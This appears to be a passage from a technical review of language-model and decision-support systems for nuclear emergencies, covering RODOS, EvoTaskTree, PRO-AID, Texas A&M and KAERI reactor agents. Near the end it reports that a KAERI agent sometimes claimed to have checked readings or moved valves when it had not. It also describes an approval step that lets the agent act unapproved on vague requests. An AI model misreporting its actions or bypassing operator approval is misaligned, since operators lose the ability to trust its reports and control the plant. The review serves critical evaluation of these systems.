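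Three participants and two project staff gave their own weights afterwards. Their weights for thyroid cancer ranged from 0.09 to 0.44, yet all five put the tablet strategy first or joint first. This is somewhat reassuring, since people with different priorities can still agree on what to do. However, when the group considered only the 95th-percentile release, evacuating the nearby town of Rauma moved narrowly into first place.

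The participants had the most trouble with uncertainty. To find their attitude to risk, the facilitator asked how many certain thyroid cancers would be as bad as an even chance of 250 or none. They settled on 50, although the gamble would cause 125 on average, so they were willing to take large risks for a chance of no cancers at all. Hämäläinen and colleagues question whether this was the participants' real attitude, because the facilitator had explained the choice as one between two medical treatments. The participants might have answered differently if asked about evacuating before a release. Overall, they were happy to get doses, health effects and costs from RODOS but doubted that decision analysis was suitable for urgent measures.

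### Is the method slow and subjective?

Xiao and colleagues cite RODOS as an example of the MCDM approach, which they consider too slow for unforeseen emergencies. The calculation is almost instant, but agreeing on criteria and weights takes much longer. Sinkko and colleagues consider two or three days ideal for a workshop, although a single day or even a few hours can be enough. In Finland, experts spent five hours preparing a list of criteria before the October group met. The criticism is therefore fair if authorities start from nothing during an accident. However, they can hold the workshop years earlier and use it to set the dose levels at which they will act, which RODOS can then apply within minutes. The STUK guide recommends the method for this kind of advance planning.

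The method has been better received for recovery decisions, which leave more time. In *Facilitating the Decision‐Making Process After a Nuclear Accident*, Van Asselt, Twenhöfel and colleagues tested a newer version of the ranking tool with panels in the Netherlands and Slovakia. The Dutch panel had 12 members, from ministries, regional safety authorities, the nuclear regulator and research institutes. They compared eight ways of dealing with a contaminated town of 25,000, from doing nothing to replacing roofs and removing soil while residents moved out for two months. With equal weights, two clean-up strategies that produced little waste and left residents in their homes ranked highest. The panel then tripled the weights of health and social acceptance. This improved the position of the strategies with relocation, but the same two still ranked highest. The most thorough clean-up ranked first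 only when health received half of the total weight.

Both panels called the weighting very subjective, so the critics and the users agree. But any decision to evacuate involves such a judgement, whether or not anyone writes it down. An authority that evacuates people at 50 millisieverts but not at 5 has decided how much disruption a given dose justifies. Weights make that decision visible, so a finance ministry that objected to participant 3's weight of zero for money could enter another number and see at once whether the recommendation changes.

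Explicit numbers can still be wrong, as the two cost scales in the Finnish case show. In the Dutch and Slovak exercise, the cost criterion included cancer treatment, so each cancer counted under both health and cost. The STUK guide specifically warns against this double counting. Readers can find such a mistake because the criteria are written down.

A language model that recommends evacuation also trades dose against cost and disruption, but its answer doesn't state the weights. It could supply some on request, and they might look sensible, but they would not necessarily be the ones that produced the recommendation. One remedy would be to keep MCDM and have the model propose the scores and weights, which the authorities would correct before the formula ranked the options. Xiao and colleagues hope that an LLM's broad knowledge will reduce subjectivity. Better knowledge can improve an estimate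 of how many cancers an evacuation would prevent, but it cannot determine how much money or disruption preventing each one is worth.

RODOS and a control-room agent would rarely support the same decisions. RODOS takes the release as given and helps authorities outside the plant decide, usually over hours, how to protect the public. It gives no advice on pumps or valves. In the Olkiluoto scenario, the crew failed to start the auxiliary feedwater or lower the reactor pressure during the first 45 minutes, the core began to melt after 50 minutes, and the release began after two hours. Germany's RODOS centre allows its on-call staff an hour and a half to start work outside office hours, according to KIT. If the call had gone out at shutdown, the first map would have been ready about 25 minutes before the release, but about 45 minutes after the core began to melt.

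## EvoTaskTree: agents that build event trees and recommend actions

In a fast accident, advice about the plant itself has to reach the control room within minutes. EvoTaskTree is meant to provide that advice using a language model. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University released the paper in January 2025 and tested the system with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and the older GPT-3.5. The system takes a written description of an accident and produces a list of actions for the operators. It works out a single response from an *event tree*, a diagram that safety engineers normally draw years before an accident, rather than scoring a few options against weighted criteria.

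### How an event tree works

An event tree begins with an *initiating event*, the first failure in an accident, such as a broken pipe. The headings across the top name the systems or functions that should respond, roughly in the order the plant needs them. At each heading, the tree splits into a success branch and a failure branch. Each complete path through the tree, which engineers call a sequence, ends in either a safe recovery or core damage, according to the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Event trees* explains that headings can cover operators' actions as well as equipment.

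To find how often a sequence will occur, an analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event, *f*<sub>0</sub>, by the probability of each outcome along the path:

$$f(\text{sequence})=f_0\prod_i P(b_i\mid b_1,\dots,b_{i-1})$$

Here *b<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome at the *i*th heading on that path, and the vertical bar means "given". Each probability has to allow for what has already happened. For example, an electric pump that normally starts 99 times in 100 won't start at all if the previous branch was a total loss of power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating events reference material* describes trees that therefore treat a later loss, such as the loss of all main feedwater, as a conditional failure.

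In a simple example, a large pipe break has a frequency of 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. Safety injection works with probability 0.99. Containment spray, which condenses steam to limit the pressure in the containment building, works with probability 0.995. If injection fails, the core overheats whether or not the spray runs, so the tree has no spray branch after that failure and has three sequences in total.

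| Sequence | Injection | Spray | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | 0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.995 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | Works | Fails | 0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.005 | 4.95 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | Fails | No branch | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The frequencies add up to 0.0001 because every pipe break has to follow one of the paths. Xiao and colleagues use a tree of this shape, but for the third sequence they multiply by both failure probabilities. That gives 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 200 times too low, and makes the total about 1% lower than the frequency of the initiating event. Their product would be correct in a larger tree that also branched on spray after injection failed, for the sequence where both fail. The sequence where injection fails but spray works would then have a frequency of 9.95 × 10⁻⁷, and the two would add up to the correct 1 × 10⁻⁶.

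The missing 1% of the frequency belongs entirely to the worst sequence. In the correct tree, a loss of injection is about twice as likely as a loss of spray alone. With the paper's formula, it is 99 times less likely, so an engineer who used these numbers to decide which failure to prepare for would choose the wrong one. The mistake doesn't affect EvoTaskTree's test scores, because the agents only have to name events and actions, not calculate frequencies.

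### Three tasks, two agents and two stores

EvoTaskTree divides the work into three linked tasks. The first is to break the initiating event down into sub-events. The second is to name the headings of the event tree, which are the safety functions the plant will need. The third is to recommend what the operators should do.

The paper's example is a steam line break with a ruptured steam generator tube. Seabrook's diagnostic steps would at first identify only the steam line break, but a system that starts by listing sub-events could account for both failures from the beginning.

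It is important to recognise both faults because they interact. After a steam line break alone, the crew isolates the damaged generator, lets it boil dry and cools the reactor through the others. After a tube rupture alone, the crew stops the leak by lowering the primary pressure to match the pressure in the isolated generator. If both faults are in the same generator, its steam side is open and there is hardly any pressure to match, so primary water keeps flowing through the tube and out of the broken line until the crew has cooled and depressurised the whole primary system. If the line has broken outside the containment building, this water doesn't collect at the bottom of the building, so the plant can't pump it back.

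A useful tree for this accident therefore needs headings for cooling through an intact generator, lowering the primary pressure, and making the water in the storage tank last, in addition to the reactor trip and injection that any large leak requires. The third task would then turn each heading into actions. For instance, isolating the damaged generator means closing its steam valve and stopping its feedwater.

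For each task, one LLM agent, the *executor*, writes an answer and another, the *validator*, judges it. Correct answers go into a library and wrong ones into a separate store. For a new accident, the software retrieves the most similar case from each and gives both to the executor, one as an example to follow and the other as a mistake to avoid. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation that mostly retrieves the system's own past answers instead of the plant's procedures.

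The approach takes few resources, and a worked example in the right format often helps a language model. But one example is very little for a combined accident. The closest match to a steam line break with a tube rupture might be a plain steam line break, and the executor would then see an answer that is correct for that case but omits the tube rupture. A search for the most similar case also returns a result even when no stored case is really similar. This is a particular problem for EvoTaskTree because it is meant for unforeseen accidents, which are the least likely to have a close precedent.

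Xiao and colleagues also supply the description of the accident, so the agents don't have to diagnose it from instrument readings. At Three Mile Island, the crew's description would have left out the leak, and the agents would have built a tree for the wrong accident. Newer models still make some diagnostic errors. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested how well LLM agents could diagnose faults from a simulated chemical plant's measurements and alarms. In 20 fault scenarios, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18, though both had a true fault among their top three every time.

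### The argument that a fast event tree is enough

Xiao and colleagues argue that emergency decision support can be reduced to building an event tree quickly. In their proof, they set every success probability to 1, replacing 0.99 and 0.995 in the pipe break example. The failure branches then disappear, the whole frequency goes to the sequence in which everything works, and the plant ends up safe.

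Advice can't do that to hardware. Suppose a safety function needs a pump that works with probability 0.99 and a crew that does its part in time with probability 0.96. The function succeeds with a probability of 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95. Perfect advice, perfectly followed, could raise this to 0.99 and no higher. Poor advice could also lower it. If the crew always followed an adviser that was right six times in seven, which is EvoTaskTree's score on its second and third tasks, the probability would fall to about 0.85. (The other figures are invented, and a wrong answer in a text test would not always do harm in a plant.)

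In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions they evaluated kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. Otherwise, the best an adviser could do was tell the operators that the plant needed to shut down. An adviser that assumes every function can succeed would have no reason to recommend a shutdown.

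An event tree also leaves out much of what a crew has to decide. It shows what could happen from the start of the accident, but the crew needs to know which functions have already failed and how long the others will last. Starting injection after a tube rupture and throttling it later fall under the same heading, so the crew can't tell from a correct list of headings when to start throttling.

The six safety functions in the Calvert Cliffs recovery procedure also already serve much the same purpose as a set of event tree headings. The most useful thing a newly generated tree could add is a warning about interactions between faults, such as the loss of water outside containment in the combined accident.

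The narrower idea that a language model can build risk diagrams quickly has better support. According to the NRC's *Top event* entry, each heading in an event tree is the starting point of a *fault tree*, which traces all the ways the system in that heading can fail. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, gave a GPT-based model a piping diagram and a description of the auxiliary feedwater system of a Korean OPR1000 plant, along with a list of possible failures and their probabilities. The model's fault tree and one built by experts both gave a failure probability of 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ and had 6,184 *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that disable the system. The results were identical in 20 separate sessions.

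So a language model can do this work accurately and repeatably when engineers supply good data and fix the modelling rules. Kim and Kim warn that ambiguities in the descriptions or omissions from the failure lists would carry over into the tree. They worked offline and had an expert tree for comparison. In an emergency, the description is likely to be ambiguous and incomplete.

Idaho National Laboratory is developing tools for the same kind of offline analysis. In *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) have a person review what the model has extracted about a system before software converts it into a fault tree. They propose scoring the result by its cut sets, because two trees can look different and still have the same logic. Suppose the experts' tree has two cut sets, one with both pumps failed and one with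 the tank valve shut. If the model gets the first right but pairs the shut valve with a power failure, half of its cut sets are correct and it has found half of the experts' cut sets. They have not yet applied the method to nuclear case studies.

Operators would learn more about EvoTaskTree's performance on its second task from a similar score than from a mark of right or wrong. An unnecessary heading wastes some of the crew's time, but a missing one can leave a safety function unattended. Ma's *A Comparative Study of PRA Methodologies for Light-Water and Advanced Reactors* describes a related difficulty at the Idaho laboratory: most safety documentation covers conventional reactors, while many expected users of the laboratory's LLM tool work on new designs. A model has less material to draw on when the plant or the accident is unusual.

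### Seventeen answers

Xiao and colleagues had 13 items for the first task and used three for testing. For the other two tasks, they had 38 items and used seven for testing. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, and EvoTaskTree with three simpler prompting methods. These were the best scores.

| Task | Items in total | Items tested | Best score | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-events | 13 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 29% to 100% |
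| Event tree headings | 38 | 7 | 6 (86%) | 42% to 99.6% |
| Operator actions | 38 | 7 | 6 (86%) | 42% to 99.6% |

The accuracy of up to 100% in the paper's abstract therefore rests on three questions. The last column shows the range of true accuracies that are compatible with each score. For three correct answers out of three, the lower end is the accuracy *p* at which a perfect score would still turn up 2.5% of the time:

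$$p^3=0.025,\qquad p\approx 0.29$$

A system that got 70% of accidents wrong would still have about a 1 in 37 chance of a perfect score on this test. Researchers would need 59 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system is right at least 95% of the time, and 299 to show with the same confidence that it is right at least 99% of the time.

The abstract also describes the agents as better than existing approaches, but the results are even weaker evidence for this claim. If EvoTaskTree and a rival method answered the same seven questions and EvoTaskTree got six right, the difference would be significant on the usual exact test for paired answers (McNemar's, two-sided, at the 5% level) only if the rival got all seven wrong. With three questions, no result could be significant. This test is too small to establish that EvoTaskTree is better than simpler prompting, though it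 may well be, since having a past example to copy is a good reason to expect an improvement.

The scores also don't measure how often all three steps would be right together. If mistakes in the three tasks were independent, the best scores would give a 73% chance (1 × 6/7 × 6/7) of a completely correct response. The real figure could be higher if the same difficult accidents cause the errors in the two tasks that scored 6/7, or lower if a poor list of headings leads to poor actions.

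Xiao and colleagues don't make entirely clear what counted as a correct set of actions. One remark could mean that they judged the third task only on its first step, but elsewhere they mark answers containing only that step as wrong, so they probably required more. The difference matters in a plant because isolating a steam generator with a broken tube doesn't stop the leak by itself.

The paper describes the test accidents as previously unencountered. They were new to the agents, but each had a reference answer, which means that somebody had already analysed it. The test therefore shows how well the system reproduces existing analyses of accidents it hasn't seen. That's a useful ability, but it is weaker than the one Xiao and colleagues want, which is to respond to accidents that the writers of emergency plans didn't foresee. The test also had no plant physics to show whether the recommended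 actions would have worked, no clock, and no human operators to read them. (Two other groups have since connected agents to a simulator.)

### Validation without an answer key

The validators judge an answer by comparing it with the correct one. This is a sensible way to sort examples into the two stores, but during an accident the correct answer isn't known. A validator would have to judge the answer without it, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well it would do that.

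Vyas and Mercangöz tested this sort of judgement in their simulated chemical plant. An LLM agent proposed actions, and they compared five ways of checking them. The first confirmed only that the plant's interface could execute the command. The second used another call to the same model to review the proposal. The third ran a copy of the plant simulation 30 minutes ahead. The last two applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, one without a simulation and one with it. Without any agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With an agent, the number of stops was as follows.

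| Check on the agent's actions | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command format only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second LLM call | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The second call made the outcome worse in two of these three series and slightly better in the other. In the first series, it approved some actions that led to a shutdown and rejected others that might have helped. With two other models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, it left the number of stops unchanged. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that two calls to the same model may make the same mistakes. This would also apply to an executor and a validator that share one model.

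In one scenario, an unchecked recommendation was worse than none. A drum in the plant was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's target level, so the controls drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. The agent whose actions were simulated beforehand instead reduced the flow through the plant, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended. Adding information to the prompt did not reliably prevent the error. In a smaller set of repeated trials, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini sometimes still proposed actions that would empty the drum, even with the relevant data.

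Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. They used small, cheap models, and a stronger one would probably review actions better. The simulation check had a perfect copy of the plant, which no real operator has. They stopped the plant's clock while the models worked, although an average decision took between 8 seconds and nearly 7 minutes, depending on the model and the check. Even so, the table is a reason not to count a second LLM as an independent safety check until someone has tested it without the answers.

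### Newer models and larger tests

No one appears to have published a rerun of EvoTaskTree with a 2026 model. A rerun would take little work for anyone with the data, and current models would very likely do better than GPT-4o. But the test is too small for a better score to mean much. Even seven correct answers out of seven would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59%.

Aviation researchers have shown that much larger tests of emergency advice are feasible. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests 12 LLM agents, including one based on GPT-5.6 Sol, on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Each agent attempts 73 tasks three times, for a total of 219 episodes. The agents have no emergency procedures and must rely on their own knowledge and the cockpit's responses. If EvoTaskTree had answered 63 of 73 questions correctly, its score would still have been 86%, but the interval would have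 narrowed to about 76% to 93%.

A nuclear test on this scale would need a simulator as well as more accident scenarios. If responses are only compared with a reference answer, any different response is counted as wrong, but there is often more than one way to keep a core cool. Researchers could run the recommended actions in the simulator to find out whether an unexpected answer was a mistake or another valid solution.

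## PRO-AID at Argonne: a physics model diagnoses and a language model explains

In EvoTaskTree, language models do the whole analysis. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), a group at Argonne, had already divided the work differently in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*. They added GPT-4 to PRO-AID, an older kind of operator support system. PRO-AID makes the diagnosis by comparing a plant's readings with equations for its pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. GPT-4 then explains the result and answers the operator's questions.

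### From a false reading to a diagnosis

The equations describe a healthy plant. For example, the heat that leaves one side of a heat exchanger must appear on the other, apart from small losses. PRO-AID puts the measured values into each equation and calculates the difference between the equation's two sides, called the *residual*. If the residual is clearly not zero, either a sensor used in that equation is wrong or some of the equipment is faulty.

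The paper's example comes from Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which circulates liquid sodium to test components for sodium-cooled reactors. A side loop purifies the sodium by cooling it almost to its freezing point, so that impurities collect on a steel mesh. On the way there, the hot sodium passes through a heat exchanger and warms the purified sodium coming back. If the flow is the same on both sides and no heat escapes, the heat balance needs only four temperatures:

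$$r=(T_{\text{hot,in}}-T_{\text{hot,out}})-(T_{\text{cold,out}}-T_{\text{cold,in}})$$

Suppose the hot sodium enters at 300°C and leaves at 200°C, while the returning sodium enters at 150°C and leaves at 250°C. The residual is 100 − 100 = 0. If the thermometer at the hot outlet now reads 10°C too high, the residual becomes 90 − 100 = −10, although nothing in the pipes has changed. (These temperatures are invented.)

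About 500 seconds into a run, METL's staff created this fault by adding 10°C to the output of TC 117, the thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) at the hot outlet. Five residuals responded about a minute later, because PRO-AID waits until it can tell a residual from measurement noise.

The heat balance can't show which thermocouple is wrong, because an error in any of the four would throw it off balance. PRO-AID therefore uses *virtual sensors*, which are values it calculates from other measurements. It has several versions of a second equation, which describes how fast heat passes between the two sides. Most versions replace one thermocouple with a virtual sensor.

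| Residual | Equation | Thermocouple replaced | Responded to the TC 117 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Heat balance | None | Yes |
| R2 | Heat transfer | None | Yes |
| R3 | Heat transfer | TC 114 | Yes |
| R4 | Heat transfer | TC 117 (inferred) | No |
| R5 | Heat transfer | TC 119 | Yes |
| R6 | Heat transfer | TC 116 | Yes |

Dave and colleagues don't list R4's inputs, but the pattern of the others makes it almost certain that R4 is the version without TC 117. The fact that R4 stayed at zero is therefore as informative as the fact that the other five responded. The six results form a *signature* that matches only one fault on PRO-AID's list, F6, an error in TC 117. If TC 116 had been wrong instead, R4 should have responded and R6 should not have.

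### How the language model gets its facts

The Symbolic Engine, an ordinary program, connects PRO-AID to GPT-4. It stores recent readings and a graph of which sensors are used in each residual and which faults would affect it. PRO-AID regularly sends it new residuals and diagnoses. The engine also had to choose what information to give the model for each question, because the version of GPT-4 tested could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time, far less than newer models. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the engine also gives the model functions for querying PRO-AID or the plant data when the operator needs more information.

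The operator has three commands. The first requests the diagnosis. GPT-4 correctly named F6 and listed the five residuals with their sensors. The second accepts any question, in this case why the system had ruled out the other faults. The third requests an assessment of one sensor's readings. For TC 117, GPT-4 cited a sudden rise in the average and spread of the readings and suggested a fault. It also correctly described TC 119 as working normally.

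The published test consists of this one fault on one loop. METL's operators injected the fault, but nobody measured whether the explanations helped them or anyone else. For PRO-AID itself, Argonne National Laboratory also lists successful tests on light-water reactors, studies with plant operators in a full-scope simulator, and equipment monitoring with data from two American utilities. Argonne doesn't mention whether the operators in the simulator had the language model.

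### Why keep the diagnosis separate

The main advantage is that the operator still has a diagnosis if the language model fails or produces nonsense. It's also possible to check the language model's output during the fault, without the answer key that EvoTaskTree's validator needed. If GPT-4 wrote that R3 depended on TC 114, the graph would show that it doesn't. Software could check every sensor and residual in an answer against the graph, though Dave and colleagues don't describe doing so.

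Operators can also test the diagnosis by assuming that TC 117 reads high, working out which residuals should respond and comparing these with the ones that did. Dave and colleagues consider this the natural way for an operator to check a diagnosis, citing a 2017 paper on operator support. PRO-AID's reasons for the diagnosis are stored in the graph, but a language model's own reasons are much harder to establish, as the next section discusses.

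However, the division between diagnosis by PRO-AID and explanation by GPT-4 isn't entirely clear. Dave and colleagues write that PRO-AID "would diagnose" the fault, but also that the agent "employs logical reasoning to deduce the fault diagnosis". If GPT-4 matched the residuals to the signature, the diagnosis depended on GPT-4 at that step. A control-room version should use ordinary code for this matching, because code can look up a pattern in a short list without error.

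The third command also relies on GPT-4's own judgement. GPT-4 described TC 119's readings as "becoming less consistent over time" but correctly concluded that the sensor was fine. An operator who read only this evidence might have suspected that the sensor was faulty.

Argonne has since added a second AI model, which can interpret images, to convert a picture of the plant's piping diagram into PRO-AID's input. If this model misses a valve, the error will be in the physics model and probably in the engine's graph too. GPT-4's explanation could then agree fully with the engine and still be wrong about the plant, so an engineer needs to check the converted diagram before anyone relies on it.

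### Faults it could miss or explain badly

PRO-AID can detect that something is wrong even when no fault on its list fits, because the residuals will still respond. The language model might then name the closest fault on the list, unless the software lets it answer "unknown". A severe accident is harder to diagnose, because it can take the plant outside the conditions that the equations describe. Once the primary water at Three Mile Island began to boil, equations for liquid flow would have failed in many places at once, and the residuals might no longer have pointed to a single cause.

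*Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Athe, Cittadino and colleagues, 2025) describes work on this problem for NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to reactor operators. NAMAC's *discrepancy checker* warns operators when a situation lies outside the data the system's models learned from. Earlier versions of the checker had only a few fixed rules and could explain little. The group first added an LLM with retrieval and extra training, and is now basing the checker's explanations on a knowledge graph, much like the one in Argonne's engine. The paper does not yet report test results.

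PRO-AID handles a single faulty sensor well. After identifying one, it drops that sensor and recalculates the virtual ones. Two simultaneous faults are harder to diagnose. Judging by the table, errors in any two of the four thermocouples would normally disturb all six residuals, because no version of the equation leaves out more than one thermocouple, so all six possible pairs would have the same signature. PRO-AID also ranks possible faults by probability, which might separate some of the pairs. Errors can also cancel out. If both hot-side thermocouples read 10°C too high, the difference between them is still correct and the heat balance stays at zero. The heat transfer equation could still reveal the error, since it also depends on the temperature gap between the two sides.

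A correct diagnosis can also come with a poor explanation, as in the Argonne example. GPT-4's explanation was that the system had ruled out the other faults because they didn't match the signature of F6, which is close to circular. A useful answer would have mentioned that R4 stayed at zero. The explanation also listed the excluded faults as F1 to F4 and F7 to F9, so an operator could reasonably wonder whether F5 was still possible. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, Argonne's engineers designed the engine to restrict the model to information from the data and the physics models. This controls the language model's input but can't prevent omissions in its explanations.

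### Two later systems at Texas A&M

In July 2025, a Texas A&M group connected GPT-4o to a physical test rig and its *digital twin*, a simulation that follows the real system and predicts its behavior. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rig, which has three fluid loops and 15.7 kilowatts of electric heaters in place of a reactor core. In the main test of the language model, the rig was idle at about 26°C. The user asked GPT-4o to analyze the rig's current state and forecast what would happen if its notional electrical output were raised to 1.89 kilowatts.

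GPT-4o received the current readings and the twin's forecast for after the increase, but it treated the forecast as what the rig should already be showing. It wrote that the present power was "significantly lower than expected" and concluded that the heaters weren't working at the required level, although the rig was idle as intended. The input labelled the forecast "expectation", which probably contributed to the error, and a clearer label might prevent it. But every number GPT-4o cited matched its input, so the kind of check Argonne's engine allows would not have caught the error.

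The rest of the answer was more sensible. GPT-4o gave the right rod position from the forecast, recommended gradual changes and listed the temperature limits. Lim and colleagues also credit it with advising 5% steps and 30-second holds, but the answer they print contains neither. The twin underpredicted electrical output by 42%, giving 1,096 watts when the true figure was 1,889, but GPT-4o's input didn't include this prediction. The group reports no trial with operators.

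AROMA-GPT, from the same laboratory, is a broader assistant for advanced reactors. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026), an April announcement, describes it as a language model combined with a physics-based digital twin, retrieval from nuclear documents, specialised tools and human oversight. It can suggest steps as well as explain what the reactor is doing, so more depends on the language model than at Argonne. An earlier university page, *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), states that its purpose is to supervise and control reactors.

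Zavier Ndum Ndum, who developed AROMA-GPT and co-wrote the testbed paper, argues that this structure matters more than the choice of reactor or language model. A twin also lets researchers test situations that would be too difficult to try on a real plant. However, many of these reactors don't exist yet, so nobody can check their twins against measurements the way Argonne did with its sodium loop. The announcement gives no test results.

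### A small model that learns reactor control

These systems give a general language model facts from a physics model. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small language model to control reactor power directly. The paper argues that general models produce plausible numbers without accounting for physics, and that a control command should be judged by its effect on the reactor.

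Their model has 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Training it on the largest dataset took six hours on one consumer graphics card. It first learned what a valid rod command looks like, then which commands produce which changes in power. For each task, it outputs six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of control rods. A simulator then carries out the command and calculates the final power. Different rod movements can reach the same power, so Lee and colleagues score the outcome rather than the similarity to a stored example. They ran 2,000 new tasks for each training set size.

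| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target power | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

A simple controller with one setting came within 5% in 40.7% of tasks, and a controller with six settings did so in 75.8%. The six-setting controller fell behind mainly on large power reductions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the best conventional controllers would do better than the one-setting version, and they haven't compared their model with those yet.

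The paper argues against general models by citing accuracies of 50 to 53% for leading ones, but these figures come from other researchers' tests, such as estimating an object's speed from a video. Lee and colleagues didn't give a general model the reactor task, with or without a simulator to check its commands. Their results show that a small model can learn this task well from enough examples, but they don't show that a larger one would do worse.

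They also depend on the starting conditions. In the main tests, the rods always began in the same position. Lee and colleagues also trained a version for two starting positions. It came within 5% in 99.6% of tasks that began from the original position and in 90.3% of those that began from the other, where its worst error was 21%. Almost all of the main model's misses came from 75 tasks in which it moved both groups of rods at once, and it succeeded in only 23 of those.

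Each task was a single planned power change in a healthy simulated reactor. Lee and colleagues state that they haven't yet dealt with sensor faults or abnormal operation, and they propose the model as one component among other safeguards. A version of the TC 117 test would be a good next step, since a controller that receives a false reading may issue a valid command for the wrong plant state.

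## The KAERI and Carnegie Mellon agents: plans that are checked before they reach a simulator

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has been connecting language models to a simulated reactor since 2024. Its agents can send commands to the simulator, whereas GPT-4 in Argonne's system could mislead an operator with a bad explanation but couldn't move a valve. KAERI has therefore had to decide how to check a model's plan before the simulator carries it out.

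Small modular reactors motivate this work. *Application of Large Language Model for Natural Language-based Human-System Interaction* (Kim, Yeom and Yu, 2024) explains that a crew of five usually runs one large reactor. Matching its output with small reactors would take many such crews, so developers want fewer operators, each running several reactors.

The group works with a training simulator that the Spanish company Tecnatom built and the IAEA distributes. It models a fictional 45-megawatt pressurised water reactor with simplified systems. The simulator has no interface for outside programs, so the researchers reverse-engineered it to read and change values in its memory. They then tested a version of Meta's Llama 3, with extra training on nuclear documents, on single typed commands, such as to read a pressure or open a valve. The model handled all 56 variables and 14 components they tried,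 as long as the commands were cleanly worded.

### From single commands to whole procedures

By May 2025 the system had three agents, one to supervise, one to monitor the reactor and one to work through written procedures. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) compared the system with a human operator. Each started the reactor and raised it to 8% power ten times. The system was about 7% faster. Its runs all took around 1,500 seconds, while the human's took about 1,500 to 1,700.

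More worryingly, the same paper reports that when the system worked through a procedure, it asked for confirmation before each step but sometimes claimed to have checked a reading or changed a value when it had done neither. It did carry out the action when told to do it again. An operator who trusted such a report would believe that a valve had moved when it hadn't, and would judge every later reading on that basis.

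Lee, Kim and Yu also simulated a steam line break. A separate neural network diagnosed a malfunction, and the language model responded by starting to cool the reactor. The cool-down failed, which they attribute to the simulator's limits.

Later that year, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) added document retrieval in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*. In their first experiment, the agent had to correct a wrong concentration of boron dissolved in the coolant, using a predictive module and the relevant documents. Operators change this concentration to adjust reactor power slowly, so a wrong value pushes the power up or down. In the second experiment, the agent had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual, without further training.

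In the slides for *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (2026), Cha reports scores of 96.67% for abnormal situations and 100% for writing procedures. The first score is consistent with 29 successes in 30 attempts. Drafting a procedure that parallels the manual could save engineers time, but it is much easier than writing one for an accident unlike any covered in a manual.

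### Approval before action

These agents acted only when an operator gave them a command. Han, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, wanted one that would notice trouble by itself. In their October 2025 system, an ordinary program outside the agent watches the plant and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit. Four parts of the agent then deal with the alarm:

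- The *supervisor* decides whether the situation needs a plan.
- The *planner* writes one in a fixed format, with a summary, the actions and their reasons, the risks, and how to undo the actions. It can't send commands.
- The *approval router* reads the operator's reply and classifies it as yes, no or a question.
- The *worker* carries out an approved plan.

The researchers tested the GPT-4o agent on two faults, one at a time. When they lowered a group of control rods to 69 steps out of 80, just past the alarm limit of 70, the agent proposed moving the rods back to 80. When they raised the power to 102%, it proposed reducing it to about 90%. The agent always waited for approval before carrying out its proposal, and it succeeded in all ten trials of each fault.

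Neither fault is a plant accident, since nothing had broken and no coolant was escaping. A fixed rule, such as "if the rods are at 70 or below, return them to 80", could have handled both. The language model mostly contributed the readable report and plan. Ten successes out of ten is also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

The approval step also has a gap that the tests didn't cover. Only plans that start with an alarm, or that the planner writes while an incident is open, go to the approval router. If an operator types a request at any other time, the plan goes straight to the worker. That does little harm when the operator asks to open a particular valve. But if the operator asks the system to "stabilise the plant", the model chooses the actions and nobody approves them before they take effect, which is autonomous control by the definition in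 the first section.

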